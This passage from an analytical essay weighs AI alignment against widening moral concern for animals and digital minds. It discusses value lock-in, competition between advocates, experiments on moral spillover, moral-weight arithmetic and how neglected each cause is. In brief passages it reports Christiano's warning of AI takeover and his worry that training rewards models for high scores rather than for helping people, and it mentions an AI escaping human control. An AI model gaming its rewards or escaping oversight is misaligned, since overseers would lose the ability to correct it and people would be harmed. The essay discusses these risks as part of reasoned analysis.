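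The totals measure how often advocacy would have something to achieve, whether or not it would succeed. They leave out futures in which no general AI takes control, and partial improvements, such as designers coming to care about some digital minds but not others. Alignment research makes a difference only if the AI would be dangerous without it, the research finds a solution, and developers use that solution. Lewis's conclusion follows only if these conditions are much more likely to be met than those advocacy depends on.

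### Alignment first, values later

Anthis agreed that AI is urgent but thought values were equally urgent because they might become locked in. Besides AI and colony ships, he worried that lock-in might happen because society had grown too large and varied for social movements to change it. Someone who accepts the rest of his case but doubts that values are so urgent might still work on AI first, since the survivors could widen their moral circles later.

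Tomasik noted that lock-in can happen without one power controlling everything, as long as distant regions can preserve their own values without others taking them over. Anthis also saw no way to bind future people to work on moral circles in exchange for an earlier generation's work on AI.

However, advocates need lock-in to happen at the right time. They won't have time to change attitudes if it comes very soon, and later generations can undo what they achieve if it never comes. An AI that is aligned and stays aligned, by contrast, doesn't need to be aligned again. Anthis thought an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves extremely fast, had a significant chance of causing lock-in. Baumann suggests that advocacy could also help without lock-in, by inspiring altruists who might influence advanced AI even if society's values later drift back.

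Some people concerned with alignment want to prevent lock-in altogether. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* argues that a small group may have to take drastic action for humanity to survive the arrival of general AI, but that the group mustn't lock in anyone's moral opinions, including those of humanity today. Anthis believed that the AI safety community generally shared this aim. But he suspected that many people would prefer to lock in an AI's values once they realized they might dislike future values.

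Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) gives some support to each side. When aims conflict, the company generally wants its Claude models to put safety first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight. It wants this because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. If people can keep correcting AI systems, a mistake about who deserves moral concern needn't be permanent, as Lewis would hope. But a company writes the guidance and people make the corrections, so their moral circles still matter, as Anthis would expect.

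There may be little time for either strategy. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said he saw a high risk of AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people. His warning mostly strengthens the case for alignment, since an AI that has escaped human control may not act on its designers' values, however wide their moral circle.

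In 2018, Anthis thought short timelines made both causes more urgent, but that if alignment was unlikely to succeed in time, wider moral concern might more easily have a partial effect. That is possible if developers keep some control over their systems. It is less plausible if AI takes over completely, and three years is very little time to change a society's attitudes.

### Competing to spread values

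Christiano (2013) had already objected to this kind of advocacy in *Against moral advocacy*, arguing that changing long-term social values wouldn't be particularly desirable even if it were possible. His examples included getting people to care more about animals, God or their ancestors. As Baumann summarizes the argument, spreading values is often zero-sum because when one group promotes its values, others respond by promoting opposing ones, and nothing changes overall.

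A reader of Anthis's essay pointed out that other groups could easily borrow its reasoning. Christians could say that, with lock-in approaching, they must stop sinners from filling the universe. Libertarians could say the same about people who violate property rights, and nationalists could insist on a universe of people who respect the flag. If everyone acted on such arguments, they would spend a lot on propaganda that mostly cancelled out. Advocates of wider moral circles and supporters of abortion rights might spend money fighting over whether foetuses count morally, when both could have bought malaria nets instead.

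This reader felt that preventing extinction was different but couldn't say exactly why. A likely reason is that most of these groups can't get what they want unless humanity survives.

Anthis replied that moral circle expansion has few committed opponents. He had never heard anyone say they liked to keep their moral circle small, and he thought most people held a narrow one casually, unlike their religion or their concern for their family. He conceded that more people would oppose including insects, and still more would oppose including simple computer programs. He also argued that alignment is uncooperative by the same standard, because some people think it would make the future worse or distract from more important problems.

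Another reply in the discussion noted that two sides can call off a contest only if both are willing to negotiate. Democrats and Republicans could agree not to donate to their respective campaigns, for example, but advocates of wider moral circles had no organized opponents among effective altruists to make such a deal with.

Baumann adds that altruistic values are almost never exact opposites, since nobody wants to minimize total welfare. He also distinguishes between giving people arguments, which helps them work out what they would endorse on reflection, and simply promoting a view. He thinks only promotion raises a problem of cooperation, and that even promotion can benefit both sides unless their values are completely opposed.

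These replies work well for familiar animals, whose welfare few people oppose in principle. They are less convincing for digital minds, where Anthis thinks the stakes are highest. People can easily agree in conversation that all sentient beings matter, but acting on that belief could be very expensive for an asteroid-mining company.

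## Whether moral concern can be widened, and how neglected the work is

Anthis's fourth premise is that work today can widen the moral circle with lasting effect, and his fifth is that very few people do this work. He discussed both in 2018 but defended the fourth most fully in the 2021 *Futures* paper.

In that paper, Anthis and Paez address anyone who wants to avoid serious wrongs, as well as people trying to do the most good. They rely on the ethical claims that all sentient beings matter at least a little and that humans currently consider only some of them. They conclude that moral circle expansion should be a priority, but never fully compare it with alignment. They also call technical research to stop AI from causing s-risks "promising", although Anthis had set it aside in 2018.

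The two ethical claims support a wider moral circle, but a donor deciding whether the next dollar should go to widening it or to alignment also needs to know how tractable and neglected the work is. Anthis covered those questions mainly in 2018.

### What counts as expansion

Under the paper's definition, a community's moral circle has expanded if some entities that once received less than full moral consideration now receive more. The definition doesn't specify who deserves consideration. If a town starts to care about a sacred rock for the rock's own sake, its circle has expanded, even if caring about rocks is a mistake. People who disagree about which beings matter can therefore still agree on whether a circle has grown.

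Gross expansion counts the beings who enter the moral circle and ignores those who drop out. Suppose a society starts caring about two groups of 100 beings each and stops caring about a group of 1,000. Its circle has expanded in the gross sense, but on net it has gained one group and lost 800 individuals. Anthis and Paez count individuals because the same beings can be divided into groups in many ways. Gross expansion is easy to find in almost any period, so it is weak evidence that moral concern is growing overall.

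*The hidden complexity of “moral circles”* also distinguishes the moral circle people report from the one their choices imply, which can be wider or narrower. Its examples are John, a vegan who doesn't care about animals but thinks cruelty to them encourages cruelty to people, and Mary, who cares about animals but finds it too much effort to change what she eats.

Factory farming suggests that many Americans resemble Mary. About 87% of US adults believe farmed animals feel pain and discomfort roughly as humans do, yet around 99% of US farmed animals live on factory farms. The share of Americans who call themselves vegetarian has stayed at about 5–6% since 1999. Anthis and Paez think that the moral circle people report is growing in some societies, but that the circle their choices imply has clearly narrowed.

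Both conclusions are open to doubt. The 87% figure measures a belief about pain, and someone can believe that a hen suffers without caring. The number of farmed animals depends partly on population and on how much meat people can afford, so it could rise without anyone caring less. Still, believing that animals suffer hasn't been enough to change what most people buy. The same could happen with digital minds. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) suggests that people might think an AI is sentient and still give it little moral standing.

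### Whether concern spreads

Campaigns for farmed animals can help digital minds only if concern for one group carries over to another, an effect psychologists call moral spillover. Anthis and Paez describe a process in which concern for a group first helps that group, and this progress then makes it easier to extend concern to others.

For the first step, they cite the historian Seymour Drescher, who found that the transatlantic slave trade was highly profitable in the years before Britain outlawed it in 1807. This makes it more likely that the trade ended because of a moral campaign than for economic reasons. For the second step, they point to the antislavery campaigners William Wilberforce and George Thorndike Angell, who also helped found animal-protection societies in Britain and Massachusetts.

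The second step has weaker support. People with unusually broad sympathies might join both causes even if neither helped the other. To show spillover across a society, one would need evidence that abolition made ordinary people kinder to animals.

One reader of the 2018 essay suggested that moral circles widen mainly because of wealth and self-interest. People whose own needs are met are more able to care about others, and conquest and forced labour become less profitable as economies develop. On this account, the Britons who fought slavery were mostly people who would lose little when it ended, and abolition also suited Britain's imperial ambitions. Drescher's finding doesn't rule this out, since the campaigners weren't necessarily those who profited from slavery. Anthis and Paez acknowledge that economic progress might explain why one moral advance tends to follow another.

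Neither explanation easily accounts for the steady rate of vegetarianism. Americans have become richer since 1999, and animal advocates have campaigned throughout, but neither growing wealth nor campaigning seems to have changed the rate much.

Psychologists have found that people who are prejudiced against other human groups also tend to be more speciesist. Both attitudes correlate with social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to rank above others. People who score higher on the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which measures how much moral concern they give to different entities, tend to be more willing to help others at a cost to themselves. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* reports that people with wider moral circles are more likely to favour helping others regardless of how close those others are to them.

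Spillover could explain these correlations, but so could a general trait that makes some people care more about everyone. If the trait explains them, persuading someone to care about hens might not make them care more about asteroid-mining programs.

### What experiments have found

Experiments can separate these explanations by changing concern for one group and then measuring concern for others. Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025), in *Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion*, did this with future people. They randomly assigned 1,582 Americans to one of three groups:

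- The first group received no appeal.
- The second imagined broken glass on a path and considered whether it matters if a child steps on it next week or in a century.
- The third wrote a speech as the head of a committee protecting future generations.

All participants then rated 30 entities from 0, outside the moral boundary, to 3, in the inner circle. Both appeals raised concern for future people by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The speech also raised average concern for human outgroups from 1.79 to 1.93, but neither appeal had a clear effect on concern for animals and nature. The list included technology and AI, but the main comparisons excluded them.

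Even the spillover to human outgroups is uncertain. Only 28% of the final participants were in the speech group, compared with about 36% in each of the others. Law and colleagues suspect that more people dropped out of the speech group because its task was demanding. If those who stayed were already more caring, their selection could explain some of the difference between groups.

Two further experiments asked people to divide 100 points of moral concern, so giving more to one group meant giving less to another. Among about 5,600 people in five countries, the broken-glass exercise raised the allocation to future people from about 10 points to about 11. Participants took about two points from their family, friends and acquaintances, while nature gained slightly. Concern for future people therefore doesn't have to come at the expense of animals. But the changes are small, and participants answered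 soon after reading that future people matter.

Attempts to raise concern for animals and AI have had mixed results. *Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Entities* (2023) reports two studies, one of 271 people and one of 273. Some participants in the first took the perspective of a pig, and some in the second took the perspective of an artificial entity. Neither exercise changed moral attitudes overall. Perspective taking seemed to help by increasing empathy, but trying to stay objective also seemed to improve attitudes, which may have hidden the effect. *Reducing speciesism* tested a video in which humans and animals swap roles, in studies of 231 and 399 people. Viewers had stronger intentions to reduce the harm they did to animals, but their speciesist attitudes and measured behaviour didn't change.

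Manoli and Pauketat reviewed the evidence on whether moral concern spills over to AI for the Sentience Institute. In one study, five- and seven-year-olds who had a dog at home treated a robot dog better than other children did. But Manoli and Pauketat found little evidence that concern carries over to AI systems with few familiar features, which would include an asteroid-mining program. They found no evidence that any intervention has a lasting effect on concern for AI.

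Spillover can also reduce concern. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) found that people judge all AIs for the actions of one, so a single badly behaved system could damage attitudes towards the rest.

Moral concern for AI well-being rose in the US between 2021 and 2023 without a large campaign to promote it. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) found the increase in nationally representative surveys with 3,500 responses in total. Chatbots became popular during those years and may have changed attitudes more than advocates did.

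Marshall, Wilks and colleagues (2025) report in *When development constricts our moral circle* that younger children have wider moral circles than older children in several domains. The common idea that moral circles widen as people learn to reason is therefore also too simple. Some exclusion may be learned, which gives advocates some hope of preventing it.

The experiments support a modest version of Anthis's fourth premise, that brief appeals can slightly increase concern for the beings they are about. But his argument requires that concern to last for years or decades, perhaps until value lock-in, and to extend to beings that don't yet exist. There is little evidence that it would do either.

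### Including too many beings

A moral circle can also become too wide. If a community shares its resources with beings that have no real claim to them, those who do have a claim get less. Anthis and Paez reply that people should weigh each moral view by how confident they are in it, and expand the circle only when that weighing supports it.

Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a program matters morally. Protecting it would reduce their welfare by 2 units and, if the program does matter, benefit it by 50 units. The expected gain is 0.1 × 50 − 2 = 3, so they should protect it even though it probably doesn't matter. If protecting it reduced their welfare by 10 units, the expected gain would be −5, and they shouldn't.

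The paper adds that people have wrongly excluded beings far more often than they have wrongly included them. Sebo agrees in *Moral Circle Explosion*, and sees little reason to think our generation is the first to include everyone it should. But Anthis and Paez also mention that some societies now care less about ancestors and supernatural beings than they once did. If those beings have no interests, people wrongly included them for a long time, so wrongful inclusion may be more common than the argument suggests.

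The essay *Digital Minds* argues that giving AI systems too many rights may be as risky as giving them too few. If so, the usual reasons for caution about animals don't directly apply to AI.

Decisions about moral weight would become especially important with a powerful AI. There are about 8 billion humans and more than 100 billion domestic animals, mostly chickens and fish. If an AI gave each animal the same weight as a human, humans would have about 7% of the total weight.

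Peter Singer's and Shelly Kagan's views both allow an AI to care about chickens without treating each chicken's welfare as equal to a person's. As Sebo explains, Singer thinks equal interests deserve equal consideration, but that some animals can suffer more than others. Kagan thinks the same suffering can matter less in a being with less sentience or agency.

Accounting for moral uncertainty can still give animals a great deal of weight. If the AI's designers are 90% confident that each animal counts for a hundredth as much as a human, and 10% confident that it counts equally, the average weight is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109. At that weight, 100 billion animals count for as much as 10.9 billion humans, more than everyone alive. Many people would call this over-expansion, which the procedure was supposed to guard against.

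Widening moral concern needn't mean taking most resources away from humans. Better housing for hens might cost people little, and most farmed animals exist only because people breed them. But an AI could face serious conflicts over land or energy, and people could make them worse by creating huge numbers of digital minds. Moral circle expansion alone doesn't settle such conflicts, because a being can receive more consideration without receiving equal consideration.

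### Tractability and neglectedness

Anthis noted some evidence against his guess that technical research is easier than social change. Small groups with little money had helped organize revolutions in Egypt, Serbia and Turkey, while technology companies often spend large sums on research that achieves little. But he didn't consider this a strong argument.

Alignment also had the better track record. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had produced an acclaimed paper on estimating the likelihood of mathematical statements not yet proved. The Sentience Institute, founded in 2017, had nearly finished its first four projects, including a case study of the British antislavery movement. Anthis attributed the difference largely to alignment's greater resources.

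AI alignment and moral circle expansion work can both backfire. Alignment research might help people build more capable AI before they can make it safe, and a confrontational protest might turn people against animal advocacy.

Which cause is more neglected depends on what one counts.

| What to count | Moral circle expansion | Alignment | More neglected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruist organizations explicitly pursuing the cause, 2018 | One, the Sentience Institute | Several, including parts of DeepMind and OpenAI | Moral circle expansion |
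| Budgets, including leading farmed-animal charities, 2016 | About $7.5 million | About $6.6 million | Alignment, slightly |

Counting mainstream animal charities such as People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals as moral circle expansion work would make alignment look even more neglected. Anthis put more weight on work explicitly aimed at improving the far future, because organizations with that aim can change tactics as they learn. He also expected moral circle expansion to remain neglected, since humans have a stronger self-interest in alignment.

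A simple model shows how much this choice matters. Suppose the value of the next dollar equals a cause's tractability divided by the money already going to it, and alignment is twice as tractable as moral circle expansion. With $6.6 million going to alignment, moral circle expansion is the better choice only if less than $3.3 million, or 44% of the $7.5 million figure, effectively widens future moral circles.

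If existing farmed-animal campaigns already do a lot for future digital minds, moral circle expansion is less neglected than Anthis claims. If they do little, it is more neglected, but farmed-animal work looks like a poor way to pursue it. He could still argue that advocates would achieve much more by choosing campaigns for their long-term effects, but he would need evidence that such campaigns exist.

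### Farmed animals or digital minds

Lewis's second objection to the 2018 essay was that effective altruists' animal work was poorly targeted for preventing bad outcomes from AI. The campaigns that help the most animals today are unlikely to be the ones that most improve an AI's values. Work on poverty and climate change can also widen moral circles, and concern for pets might encourage concern for other animals. Lewis argued that if the attitudes of AI developers matter most, advocates should try to reach them directly, and playfully suggested a petting zoo at DeepMind.

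Anthis replied that farmed-animal advocacy was more neglected than these alternatives and more relevant to the futures he feared. Farmed animals are numerous and mostly ignored, as exploited digital minds might be. He was less worried about digital companions that resemble cats and dogs. He thought targeting AI researchers could seem aggressive and provoke a backlash, and that their views might be hard to move far from those of the people around them.

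Another reader asked why the same reasoning didn't favour wild animals, who are even more numerous and neglected. Anthis answered that the worst futures would probably involve less suffering from natural causes. He also thought advocacy for digital minds was more neglected than advocacy for wild animals.

The founders decided against starting with digital minds, largely because Anthis thought a new charity would struggle to attract support for such an unfamiliar cause. Interest in meat grown without slaughter had created opportunities to help farmed animals, and he argued that the charity should focus on them for "at least the next year or two".

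By 2021, Anthis and Paez were recommending early work on behalf of the global poor, animals and future generations affected by climate change. They still thought concern for farmed animals might be a "gateway" to concern for very different future beings. They suggested campaigning for animals' legal personhood, partly because it might set a precedent for digital minds.

Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, writes that the Institute has since shifted its focus to digital minds, although it still runs a survey on animals and food. Its current projects study beliefs about AI sentience, discrimination based on what a mind is made of, and spillover from interactions with robots in Japan. This focus is closer to what Lewis recommended, although the work is mostly research rather than public advocacy.

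Work on digital minds also receives more support than it did in 2018. *Digital Minds in 2025* reports that the Digital Sentience Consortium issued the first large-scale funding call for work on AI consciousness, sentience and moral status. The consortium brings together Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund. *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI* reports that Longview opened another round in 2026, offering fellowships and project grants. *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution* describes two new organizations in early 2026 and more training programmes for researchers.

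Anthis's 2018 count of one organization is therefore out of date, and it is easier to start work on digital minds than it was then. But the funding gap with alignment may not have closed. Anthis already thought in 2018 that alignment budgets were growing faster, and we can't tell from new grants for digital minds how the totals compare now. Much of the new work is also about whether AI systems are sentient, rather than how to make people care about them if they are. If only work on the second question counts as moral circle expansion, the cause may still be highly neglected.
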